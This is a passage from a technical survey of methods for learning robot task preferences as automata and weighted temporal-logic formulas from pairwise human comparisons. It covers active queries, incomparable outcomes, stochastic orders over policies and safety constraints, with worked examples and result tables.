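Shah allows membership queries but tries to use fewer of them. His program learns a DFA, which only accepts or rejects runs. He assumes less about the judge's preferences than REMAP does. The judge must never prefer an unacceptable run to an acceptable one, but may prefer one acceptable run to another or find two runs impossible to compare.

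For example, a person might prefer a dry delivery in 10 steps to one in 30. REMAP would treat the two runs as having different outputs. Shah's program would rule out only the automata that accept the slower run and reject the faster one. A tie rules out every automaton that accepts one run and rejects the other, and an answer of "impossible to compare" rules out none.

Comparisons alone cannot identify the automaton under this assumption, because an automaton that accepts everything and one that rejects everything are both consistent with any set of comparisons. The program therefore always needs some labels.

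The user sets a penalty for asking each kind of question. In each round, the program finds two automata that fit all the answers so far, along with sequences on which they disagree. It then picks one membership query and one comparison that should each rule out as many candidates as possible, and asks one of the two based on penalty and expected progress.

It estimates that progress in two ways. The first assumes the least helpful answer other than "impossible to compare", and the second averages the results of similar past questions. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option works better, sets how much to rely on each estimate. For example, if the judge can rarely compare two runs, the second estimate shifts the program towards membership queries.

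Shah tested this on a robot in a grid with coloured tiles. The robot started with the rules that it had to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava. It had to learn that after stepping on a blue water tile, it must visit a brown drying tile before charging. A program answered the questions, and about one comparison in ten had no answer.

Shah's program asked for fewer labels as the weight given to a label rose relative to a comparison. Each time this relative weight doubled, the program made about two extra comparisons for each label it avoided. A version of L* needed 11 labels for this task. Shah's program needed fewer when a label counted four times as much as a comparison, though it asked more questions in total.

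He also used the Tomita languages, seven small sets of sequences that researchers often use to test automaton learning. The table shows the average number of questions when a label has eight times the weight of a comparison. The last two columns multiply Shah's averages by these weights and leave out equivalence queries, since both methods needed the same number.

| Language | Labels only | Mixed: labels | Mixed: comparisons | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
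|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Mixing the two kinds of question always reduced the number of labels needed, but not always the total cost. On languages 4 and 7, which needed the most labels, the mixed method cost more than asking for labels alone, whether a label cost one, two or four times as much as a comparison. At equal prices, it cost more on all seven languages. Since the program is supposed to take prices into account, it apparently asks for too many comparisons in the harder cases. Shah notes that the number of comparisons varied a lot between runs and that the selection of questions could be improved.

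The problem may get worse with larger automata. Language 4 consists of all sequences with no more than two zeros in a row, and Shah extended it to allow longer runs of zeros. When a label counted as much as eight comparisons, the six-state version took an average of 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons. When labels and comparisons counted equally, it took 32.4 labels and 34.6 comparisons, so each label saved required about 21 extra comparisons.

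The method handles errors better than REMAP. When answers contradict each other, for example if the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the solver identifies a set of answers that cannot all be true. The program can then drop them or ask the judge to reconsider. In an experiment in which up to 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, the program needed more questions as errors became more frequent, because it had to discard more answers. The solver cannot detect a wrong answer that contradicts no other answer, so Shah suggests a final round of redundant questions.

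### People's comparisons and a trained policy

The judges in all these experiments were programs with a known automaton. Shah cites earlier studies in which people found comparisons easier than labels and made fewer mistakes with them. Those studies did not test whether people can make the comparisons that his program or REMAP would request. Both programs choose sequences that help distinguish between possible automata, and these sequences may look strange to a person. For example, a person using REMAP might have to decide whether it is better to visit the dock three times without a package or to stand in the water twice.

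Smith and Wang presented their work as a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025. They had real people watch and compare examples of robot behaviour, and a program used their preferences to infer a weighted finite automaton. *WFA-IRL* (2021) had used the same kind of automaton in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a task from demonstrations.

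A weighted finite automaton assigns a number to each sequence. Each transition has a weight, and each state has a final weight that applies if the sequence ends there. The automaton multiplies the weights along a path, including the final weight, and adds the products if a sequence allows several paths. For the delivery task, every transition could have weight 1, except steps onto wet floor, which would have weight 0. The final weights could be 0 for "nothing done", 0.5 for "package held" and 1 for "delivered". The sequence ∅, {p}, ∅ then has value 0.5, and reaching the dock raises it to 1. Any sequence that includes wet floor has value 0, because one factor in the product is 0.

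Such a number can measure progress before the task is complete. Smith and Wang's automaton tracks the robot's progress and shapes its learning, so people's comparisons help train the policy throughout. In a case study in Minigrid, a collection of small gridworlds, agents learned tasks whose steps had to be done in order, which they would otherwise have failed to learn.

This is the most direct evidence that an automaton learned from people's comparisons can be good enough to train a policy. But one case study in a small gridworld is little evidence of how well the method would work in a warehouse, where there are more propositions, runs are longer, and people may disagree about what counts as progress.

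People may agree that holding the package is better than having nothing, but a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether holding it should get a weight of 0.5 or 0.9. A poor weight can change the best policy if the automaton's value is itself the reward, but not if the designer uses that value only for potential-based shaping.

Like RLAF, Smith and Wang's approach can only use runs the robot has already made. REMAP and Shah's program avoid this limit by composing their own sequences, but the robot may be unable to perform some of them. An engineer would have to describe or animate those for the judge. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) works with a fixed set of comparisons and leaves the choice of further questions to future work.

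## Several temporal goals that cannot all be ranked

REMAP and QUINTIC need a judge who can compare any two sequences. Shah's program accepts the answer "impossible to compare" but cannot use it to rule out any automaton. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) treats incomparability as part of the preference and represents it with a new kind of automaton.

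### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose one delivery takes 10 steps but passes close to a worker, and another takes 30 steps but stays well away from everyone. The warehouse owner may be unable to say which is better. Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons this can happen. A decision may be due before all the information about the preference is available, for example because the robot has lost contact with a server. Or there may be no common standard for comparing the outcomes, as with the quality of an apple and that of a banana.

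Incomparability is different from a tie. If the two deliveries were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But a run that passes the same worker and takes 9 steps is better than the 10-step run, and the owner probably still can't compare it with the slow one. No reward function reproduces these answers. A reward function would have to give the two original runs the same return, because neither is better, and would then rank the 9-step run above the slow one.

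The Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation. Suppose the owner, when forced to choose, picks the 10-step run over the slow one half of the time, and the 9-step run over the 10-step run 90 per cent of the time. The model then predicts that the owner will also pick the 9-step run over the slow one 90 per cent of the time. If the owner in fact picks it only half of the time, no rewards fit all three figures. Christiano and colleagues let people decline a comparison but dropped the pair from the training data, so their reward model still ranked the two segments.

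Inconsistent answers are part of the evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews experiments in which people's stated preferences changed with the wording or the method of asking, which suggests that they had no clear preference to report. But complete preferences can also fit people's choices well. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose one or more items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them behaved approximately as if they were maximising a utility function, and they typically had more than three genuine ties. A judge therefore needs separate answers for "equally good" and "can't compare".

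### An automaton with ranks

A preference automaton has states and transitions like a DFA, but no accepting states. Instead, each state has a rank, and the ranks are partially ordered. To compare two sequences, a program runs the automaton on both and looks up the ranks of the states where they end. The sequences tie if the ranks are the same, and they are incomparable if the order does not relate the ranks.

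In the example that Rahmani and colleagues use throughout, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden owned by Bob. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

- "Tulips first": the robot pollinates tulips, then at least one other type.
- "Others first": it pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- "Tulips only".
- "Little": it pollinates nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

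Each outcome corresponds to an LTLf formula. For example, "tulips first" is (¬daisies ∧ ¬orchids) U (tulips ∧ X F(daisies ∨ orchids)). Bob likes "tulips first" best and "little" least, and he can't compare "others first" with "tulips only".

The automaton has six states. One state each represents "tulips first", "others first" and "tulips only". The other three, for nothing, only daisies and only orchids, share the rank "little". Three pairs of sequences show the possible verdicts:

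- Tulips then daisies is better than orchids then daisies.
- Orchids then daisies is incomparable with tulips alone.
- Orchids alone ties with doing nothing.

Bob's order makes sense if he has two criteria, whether the robot starts with tulips and whether it pollinates two types, and refuses to trade one against the other. "Tulips first" meets both, "little" meets neither, and each of the other outcomes meets one. Two numbers per outcome can therefore represent the order exactly, but a single number cannot.

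*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) shows how to build the automaton from the formulas. The program runs a DFA for each formula in parallel, records which formulas a sequence satisfies, and keeps only the most preferred of these. One sequence is at least as good as another if every formula kept for it is at least as good as some formula kept for the other.

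This rule allows goals to overlap, but it can rank a run that achieves one goal above a run that achieves two. Suppose the delivery robot has two customers and the owner can't rank "serve customer 1" against "serve customer 2". A run that serves only customer 1 is at least as good as a run that serves both, because both runs achieve "serve customer 1" and a goal is as good as itself. But the run that serves both is not at least as good as the run that serves one, because it also achieves "serve customer 2", which is not at least as good as "serve customer 1". A designer can avoid this by adding "serve both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the others. Bob's four outcomes do not overlap, so the problem doesn't arise in the garden.

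### When is one policy better than another?

The planner runs the preference automaton alongside the environment, as it would an ordinary DFA. The final state of the product process shows which outcome the robot achieved. But rain or a bird can interrupt the robot, so a policy gives each outcome a probability, and the planner must compare these probabilities.

Rahmani and colleagues use three methods from the theory of stochastic orders. Each compares policies by their probabilities of reaching certain sets of outcomes. One policy is better than another if none of its probabilities is lower and at least one is higher. The table shows the sets for Bob's garden and two invented policies.

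| Policy | Tulips first | Tulips first or others first | Tulips first or tulips only | Anything but little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: half tulips first, half little | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle: half others first, half tulips only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weak order compares the policies by the probability, for each outcome, of getting that outcome or a better one. These probabilities are in the first three columns, so the gamble is better. The weak* order compares them by the probability, for each outcome, of avoiding it and everything worse. These are in the last three columns, so the middle policy is better. The strong order compares them by the probability of every set that includes all outcomes better than its members. This uses all four columns, so neither policy is better.

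Bob's order of the outcomes doesn't determine which of these rankings is right. The gamble is better for an owner who cares mostly about the best outcome, and worse for one who mainly wants to avoid the worst. Only the strong order leaves the gamble unranked. If one policy is better under the strong order, its expected value is at least as high for any numbers consistent with Bob's order. The weak and weak* orders compare more policies, but their rankings depend on an attitude to risk that Bob never specified.

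Decision theorists have not settled how to combine incomplete preferences with chance either. The dominant approach uses a set of utility functions and values uncertain options by their expected utility. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, on a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and the plausible principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper suggests giving up independence.

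### Computing policies for the garden

A policy is non-dominated if no other policy is better. Rahmani and colleagues find such policies by treating each column as a separate objective, giving each objective a weight, and maximising the weighted sum with dynamic programming. Different weights can lead to different non-dominated policies.

The weights act as an ordinary reward at the end of the run. Under the weak order, "tulips first" counts towards all three objectives, so if the weights add up to 1, it is worth 1. "Others first" is worth the weight of the second column, "tulips only" the weight of the third, and "little" 0. The two middle outcomes are therefore worth at most 1 in total, which is why the gamble wins. Under the weak* order, they are worth at least 1 in total, and under the strong order, each can have any value between 0 and 1. The planner still needs weights to compute a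 policy, but it can try many combinations instead of committing to one.

The robot in the experiment has a battery that lasts 12 steps, cannot pollinate in the rain, and has to hide whenever it meets the bird. The product process has 36,649 states. Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order, and none of the resulting policies dominated another under the same order, as their theorem predicts. The table shows four policies for the weak order, with the weights converted into values for the middle outcomes.

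| Value of others first | Value of tulips only | P(tulips first) | P(others first) | P(tulips only) | P(little) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.412 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.689 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |

No policy in the experiment achieved "tulips first" much more than 24 per cent of the time, because it takes at least 12 steps and any interruption makes it fail. The policies differ mainly in what they achieve when they fail at it. Bob would have to choose between a robot that usually delivers "others first" and one that usually delivers "tulips only", two outcomes he could not rank. The planner does at least give him the probabilities and remove the policies that no one with his preference order should want.

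In a second scenario, the robot reached the intended cell only 70 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the most likely outcome changed from "tulips only" to "others first" under all three orders. The probability of "tulips first" fell from 0.241 to 0.008 under the weak order, 0.002 under the strong order and 0.000 under the weak* order. This fits the values that equal weights imply for each middle outcome (one third, one half and two thirds), because the robot has less reason to risk a middle outcome for the best one when the middle outcome is worth more.

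All of this is planning rather than learning, because the program is given the transition probabilities in advance. A reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle maximise the same final reward by trial and error, but the experiments didn't test this.

Other planners avoid choosing weights by giving weaker guarantees. Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, look for strategies that improve on the outcome the robot can currently achieve, either with positive probability or with probability 1. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, consider a game against an opponent with the opposite preferences. They repeatedly remove the best remaining outcomes and number each outcome by the round in which it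 was removed, starting from 0. In the garden, "tulips first" would get 0, both middle outcomes 1 and "little" 2. This number doesn't show whether the middle outcomes tie or are incomparable, but Kulkarni and colleagues prove that it is enough to find a strategy with the best worst-case outcome.

### Planning with a strict list of priorities

Minimum-violation planning, by contrast, requires a total order over the goals. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), the mission is an ordered set of LTL formulas. When the robot can't satisfy them all, the planner selects which low-priority ones to violate.

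*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for STL. A standard planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If that fails, the minimum-violation planner compares trajectories on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Suppose the delivery robot's rules, in order of importance, are to avoid people, stay dry and arrive within 50 steps. If two trajectories both avoid people but only one stays dry, the planner chooses the dry one, however late it arrives. Because the resulting trajectory breaks a rule by design, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated check approve it first.

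A strict list is easy to state and settles every comparison between two trajectories. It suits traffic rules, where most people would readily rank avoiding a collision above keeping to a lane. But Bob would have to rank "others first" against "tulips only", and the planner would follow his ranking even if he had chosen it at random.

The list also ranks outcomes without determining which gambles are worth taking, as with the delivery robot's guaranteed "package only". Rahmani and colleagues point out that planners for deterministic systems cannot compare probability distributions. With a total order, the three stochastic orders agree with each other, and they all leave choices like the robot's undecided.

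### Learning the automaton from a fixed set of comparisons

Bob may find it easier to compare examples than to write four formulas. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu infer both the goals and their order from such comparisons. Their program takes a fixed sample in which each entry contains two sequences and one of three answers: the sequences tie, one is strictly better, or they are incomparable.

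Finding the smallest preference automaton that fits an arbitrary sample is hard. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether one with at most k states exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because a program only has to run it on every sequence and compare the verdicts with the answers. To show that finding one is hard, they start from a problem already known to be hard, finding the smallest DFA that accepts one list of sequences and rejects another. They turn the two lists into comparisons in which all accepted sequences tie, all rejected sequences tie, and every accepted sequence beats every rejected one. A preference automaton with k states fits these comparisons exactly when a DFA with k states fits the lists, so a fast method for preference automata would also solve the DFA problem. The proof uses no incomparable pairs, so the task is hard even when the preference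 is a total order with two ranks.

The algorithm is fast because it is not guaranteed to find the smallest automaton for every sample. A small version of the delivery task shows how it works. Let p stand for a visit to the package and d for a visit to the dock. The sample contains the empty sequence, d, p, dp and pd. The judge prefers pd to p and p to the empty sequence, and considers d tied with the empty sequence and dp tied with p.

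1. The program puts sequences that tie, directly or through a chain of ties, into the same group. This gives three groups, and the strict answers order them.
2. It builds a tree with a state for every sequence in the sample and every beginning of one. Here there are five states.
3. It goes through the states from the shortest sequence to the longest and tries to merge each with an earlier one. If a merged state has two transitions with the same symbol, their targets must merge too. The program rejects a merge that would join states from different groups.

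The program first merges d with the empty sequence. Visiting the package from the merged state then leads to both p and dp, so these must merge too, which is allowed because they tie. Any other merge would join different groups. The result has three states: nothing done, package held, and package delivered. The program has learned to ignore dock visits made before the package is picked up.

### What the sample must contain

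The algorithm provably returns the smallest correct automaton, in polynomial time, if the sample is characteristic. This involves four conditions:

- The sample covers every transition of the true automaton.
- For any two states that the program must keep apart, some continuation leads from them to sequences that the answers distinguish.
- At least one complete sequence in the sample ends in each state.
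- Every tie and every strict preference between sequences in the sample follows from the answers, directly or through a chain.

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on the garden automaton. They generated random sequences with an average length of three, and a program with access to the true automaton compared each sequence with a third or a half of the others. The table shows how many of ten samples led to the correct automaton.

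| Sequences in sample | Each compared with a third | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

The largest samples took an average of 40 seconds to process, so computing time was not an obstacle. From 300 sequences upwards, the main problem was the last condition, which requires enough comparisons to connect all the ties. The rank "tulips only" is probably a weak point, because it contains only sequences of repeated tulip visits, and a random sample includes few different ones. If there are four, and the program compares each pair with probability one third, the ties connect all four only 28 per cent of the time. With probability one half, this rises to 59 per cent.

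### Missing and contradictory answers

A person could not easily supply such a sample. Comparing each of 200 sequences with 100 others requires at least 10,000 comparisons. At three to five seconds each, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, that takes 8 to 14 hours. Bob also couldn't tell whether his sample was characteristic, since checking requires the true automaton.

When a tie is missing, the algorithm can report an incomparability that does not exist. In the delivery example, suppose the judge says that dp is better than the empty sequence but never compares dp with p. The algorithm then puts p and dp into different groups. It can no longer merge d with the empty sequence, so it keeps all five states. It also reports that holding the package after an early dock visit is incomparable with both p and a delivery. The algorithm orders the groups using only ties and strict answers,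 so "I can't compare these" has the same effect on the order as no answer.

Contradictions are worse. Suppose Bob accidentally says that one "tulips first" sequence ties with doing nothing. If the other ties are complete, the program puts all sequences with the best and worst outcomes into one group. The strict answers then rank this group both above and below "others first", which creates a cycle, so the result is no longer a partial order. A single reversed answer can also create a cycle, and a judge with a 1% error rate will make about 100 errors in 10,000 answers. Rahmani and Fu used only error-free answers, and their algorithm lacks a step like the one in Shah's program for removing contradictions.

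Some cycles may not be errors. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incompleteness and intransitivity in people's choices under uncertainty, and intransitivity can produce such cycles. The paper notes that a model allowing both is coherent in principle, but that nobody has yet put one into the standard form for choice under uncertainty and tested it on data. A preference automaton cannot represent a cycle, because its ranks must form a partial order.

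Rahmani and Fu also did not train a policy from a learned automaton, and they leave the connection with planning to future work. Errors in the automaton could change how the planner ranks policies. Suppose missing ties split "others first" into "orchids first" and "daisies first", which the automaton treats as incomparable. One policy always pollinates two types, starting with orchids half of the time and with daisies the other half. A second policy achieves "tulips first" half of the time and "little" otherwise. The first policy has only a 0.5 probability of "orchids first" or better, and the same for "daisies first". The weak order therefore ranks the second policy higher, although with the correct automaton it would rank neither above the other. The strong order avoids this mistake, because missing answers can only increase the number of policies it cannot compare.

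## Keeping a rule fixed while learning preferences

Every part of an automaton learned from comparisons depends on the judge's answers, including the parts that matter for safety. A warehouse owner may not want to leave some rules to the judge. For example, the robot must stay away from the wet patch, and the comparisons should only determine how it drives while following that rule. One way to do this is to put adjustable weights inside a fixed formula. Another is to learn a reward from comparisons and impose the rule as a separate constraint.

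### Weights inside the formula

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added positive weights to the operators of STL. The weights change the robustness, the number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula, but they don't change which runs satisfy it. In the simplest version, which later work uses, a conjunction of two parts with robustness r₁ and r₂ has the weighted robustness

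min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

"Or" takes the maximum of the weighted scores. "Always" and "eventually" have one weight for each time step, so an early arrival can count for more than a late one.

Suppose the delivery robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from the wet patch and at least 0.5 metres from staff. The margins r₁ and r₂ are the distances beyond those limits. Three runs score as follows:

| Run | r₁ (wet patch) | r₂ (staff) | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (3, 1) |
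|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Run B ranks first under equal weights, and run A ranks first under the weights (3, 1). Run C came too close to the water, so it ranks below both under any positive weights, however much room it gave the staff.

By a soundness theorem, the weighted robustness of a formula always has the same sign as the unweighted robustness, provided the weights are positive. Multiplying a number by a positive weight does not change its sign. A minimum is positive exactly when all its entries are, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one is. The result follows by applying these facts from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. Therefore, whatever the judge answers, no choice of positive weights can rank a run that violates the formula above one that satisfies it with some margin.

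The weights are easy to misread because a large weight makes a satisfied rule less influential. In the simple version, the weights (3, 1) triple the margin from the water, so the margin from staff is more likely to be the minimum, and A wins because it gives the staff more room. A large weight on a violated rule makes that rule more influential and the score worse, as it does for C.

Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this reversal. They divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get an importance p, then multiply a satisfied part by 1 − p and a violated part by p. With the weights (3, 1), the importances are 0.75 and 0.25, so A scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and B scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. B therefore ranks first, whereas the simple version ranks A first with the same weights.

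In an example by Mehdipour and colleagues, a car must reach a goal on a two-lane road without leaving its lane, but an obstacle blocks the lane. Every trajectory to the goal breaks a rule, and the weights determine which violation is less bad. Soundness doesn't help here, since it only separates satisfying trajectories from violating ones.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Mehdipour and colleagues assumed that the user could supply the weights. Few people could say whether the margin from the water deserves a weight of 3 or 1.6, but most could say which of two runs they prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) therefore learns the weights from such comparisons.

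If a person prefers run A to run B, A's score of 0.5w₁ must exceed B's score of 0.8w₂, so w₁ must be more than 1.6 times w₂. Only this ratio matters in the example, and each further comparison can narrow its range. Karagulle and colleagues prove that, for formulas in general, nothing is lost by searching only weights up to 1. If no weights fit all the answers, the program looks for weights that order the most pairs correctly.

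One way to search for the weights is to replace the minimums and maximums with smooth approximations and follow the gradient. Another is to draw 1,000 random sets of weights and pick a good one. In tests, random sampling did at least as well and was much faster. Coarser approximations can make the gradient method converge more easily but may break soundness during the search. The final weights are still positive, so the soundness theorem applies again once the program returns to exact minimums and maximums.

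Rules that require equality need special treatment. A vehicle at a stop sign must reach a speed of exactly zero, so its robustness is at most 0, and all vehicles that stop properly receive the same value. Karagulle and colleagues replace the equality with a signal that is plus infinity when it holds and minus infinity when it doesn't. The other parts of the formula then determine the ranking of vehicles that stop.

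In a pilot study, eight people aged 25 to 35 compared simulated drives in two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, the researchers generated 100 drives that obeyed the traffic rule and showed each person 50 pairs. They trained each method on 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15, using ten random splits. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each method predicted correctly. The Bradley–Terry model and the support vector machine, a standard classifier, used each drive's frequency features and unweighted robustness.

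| Scenario | Weighted STL, random sampling | Weighted STL, gradient | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4 | – | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The gradient method was too slow for the pedestrian crossing. Otherwise, the differences were small for a study of eight people, so the main result is that the fixed formula did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

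The methods differed much more when one drive broke the stop-sign rule. For one participant, the researchers tested each method on 100 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful drive. After training on lawful drives only, the Bradley–Terry model preferred the lawful drive in 40 per cent of pairs and the classifier in 31 per cent. When the researchers added 50 of these pairs to the training data, the Bradley–Terry model scored 87 per cent on the remaining 50 and the classifier scored 100 per cent. Weighted STL scored 100 per cent both times, as the theorem guarantees. The classifier needed examples of the violation to reach 100 per cent, and it might still fail on a kind of violation missing from the data.

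Karagulle and colleagues noted that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming for participants, and planned to choose more informative pairs in later work. They also asked each person the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods made worse predictions for people who answered less consistently.

### Finding the best weights

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* turns the search for weights into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists, a proof that random sampling cannot provide.

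The obstacle is that weights multiply each other. If "always" has a weight for each time step and the conjunction inside it has a weight for each part, a single reading gets the product of two unknown weights. The method removes these products in two steps:

1. It prunes parts of the calculation that cannot affect the result. In the earlier example, the scores for being near the dock were −3.7, −1.7 and 0.2. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so only the last reading can determine the score, whatever the weights. The program removes the others. If the run violated the formula, the program would remove the positive parts instead.
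2. All the remaining numbers now have the same sign, so the program can take logarithms of their sizes. The product w · r becomes ln w + ln r, which is linear in the unknown ln w. The condition that w₁ must be more than 1.6 times w₂ becomes ln w₁ − ln w₂ > 0.47.

Logarithms preserve order, so these steps don't change which weights are best.

The paper first tests the method on a simulated robot that has to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The training data consists of five synthetic comparisons. Reversing one answer, or all five, produces visibly different trajectories. This shows that the method responds to its data, but not that people would like the trajectories.

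A larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula combined laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 finishing orders, then ranked the 2025 drivers. The table shows the percentage of driver pairs ranked in the right order. The figures for random sampling are averages.

| Formula and cars | Random sampling: training | Random sampling: 2025 | Mixed-integer: training | Mixed-integer: 2025 |
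|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Full formula, all cars | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The mixed-integer method always fitted the training races better, but it predicted the 2025 race better in only one of four cases. It overfitted badly in the last row. The solver had a four-hour limit, so even the training results may not be optimal.

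Finishing order in this task depends mainly on total race time, which the recorded lap times and pit stops nearly determine. But a weighted minimum depends on one critical reading per driver, so no choice of weights can make it add up the times from all 53 laps.

The paper also ranks the parts of the formula by importance, and starting position ranks first when only finishers are included. These rankings need careful interpretation because, other things being equal, the part with the largest weight in a satisfied conjunction is the least likely to determine the score.

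### Which rankings the weights can produce

If no weights produce the judge's ranking, even unlimited comparisons and a perfect solver cannot recover it. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable on a set of runs if, for each possible strict ranking of the runs, some choice of weights produces that ranking. The formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set on which it is rank-realizable.

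Their first example is a conjunction of two requirements and four runs with the margins (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). For the delivery robot, run 1 would stay far from the water but pass close to staff, and run 4 would do the reverse. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights:

| w₁/w₂ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
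| 1/4 to 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 to 16 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Above 16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The weights can produce six of the 24 possible rankings. The paper lists seven, but two of those don't occur for any ratio, and it omits "3, 2, 4, 1". The argument is the same with either number. No weights can fit the preference of a judge who likes run 1 best and run 4 second best.

Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" solves the problem in this example. The new formula means the same thing, but each copy has its own weights, and the score is the larger of two weighted minimums. With suitable weights, a different weight determines each run's score, and changing these four weights slightly produces all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" does not help here, because the minimum of two weighted minimums is another weighted minimum. In the experiments, the pattern was reversed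 for a formula that starts with "or". Copying it with "or" left the largest capacity found at 2, while copying it with "and" raised this to 4.

The program cannot learn some preferences, however many times a designer copies the formula. Suppose run D has margins of 0.4 and 0.7, both smaller than run B's margins of 1 and 0.8. D then scores lower than B under all positive weights. If the owner prefers D because it was faster, the program cannot learn this until somebody adds speed to the formula.

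Karagulle and colleagues also applied their test to twelve trajectories for the robot navigation task. The test could not confirm that the formula can produce every ranking of them, probably because some of the trajectories are almost identical. The formula may still be able to do so, since passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. They also found that the formula's capacity is at least 45. This means that 45 suitable signals exist mathematically, but a real robot may be unable to follow them.

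High capacity also has a drawback. A formula that can produce every ranking of the training runs can reproduce every mistake the judge made. The soundness theorem limits which mistakes it can reproduce, because satisfying runs must rank above violating ones. With three satisfying runs and two violating ones, at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 rankings are possible.

### From a learned formula to a controller

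Once the weights are known, a planner can search for the control inputs whose trajectory has the highest weighted robustness. Mehdipour and colleagues subtract a penalty for control effort and require the robustness to exceed a small threshold of at least zero, which ensures that the trajectory satisfies the original formula. In their case study, a robot could visit either of two regions on its way to a third, and the planned path went through the one with the higher weight.

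The guarantee depends on the planner's model of the robot's motion, and "safe" means only that the robot satisfies the formula. The stop-sign formula in the driving study refers only to the vehicle's own position and speed, so a vehicle could satisfy it and still hit another car.

The guarantee also concerns single trajectories, so it doesn't automatically extend to a policy in an uncertain environment. Maximising expected robustness, weighted or unweighted, can still favour a policy that breaks the rule in many runs. To prevent this, the designer has to constrain the probability of a violation directly.

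### A temporal-logic constraint on a learned reward

Such a constraint also works with a reward model that has nothing to do with STL. If R̂ is a reward model fitted to comparisons and φ is an LTL formula, the task is to

maximise E[R̂(τ)] subject to P(τ satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the violation probability that the owner accepts. The comparisons can now express preferences that the formula doesn't mention, such as speed. The policy also needs the automaton's state, as in the product process, because the formula depends on history.

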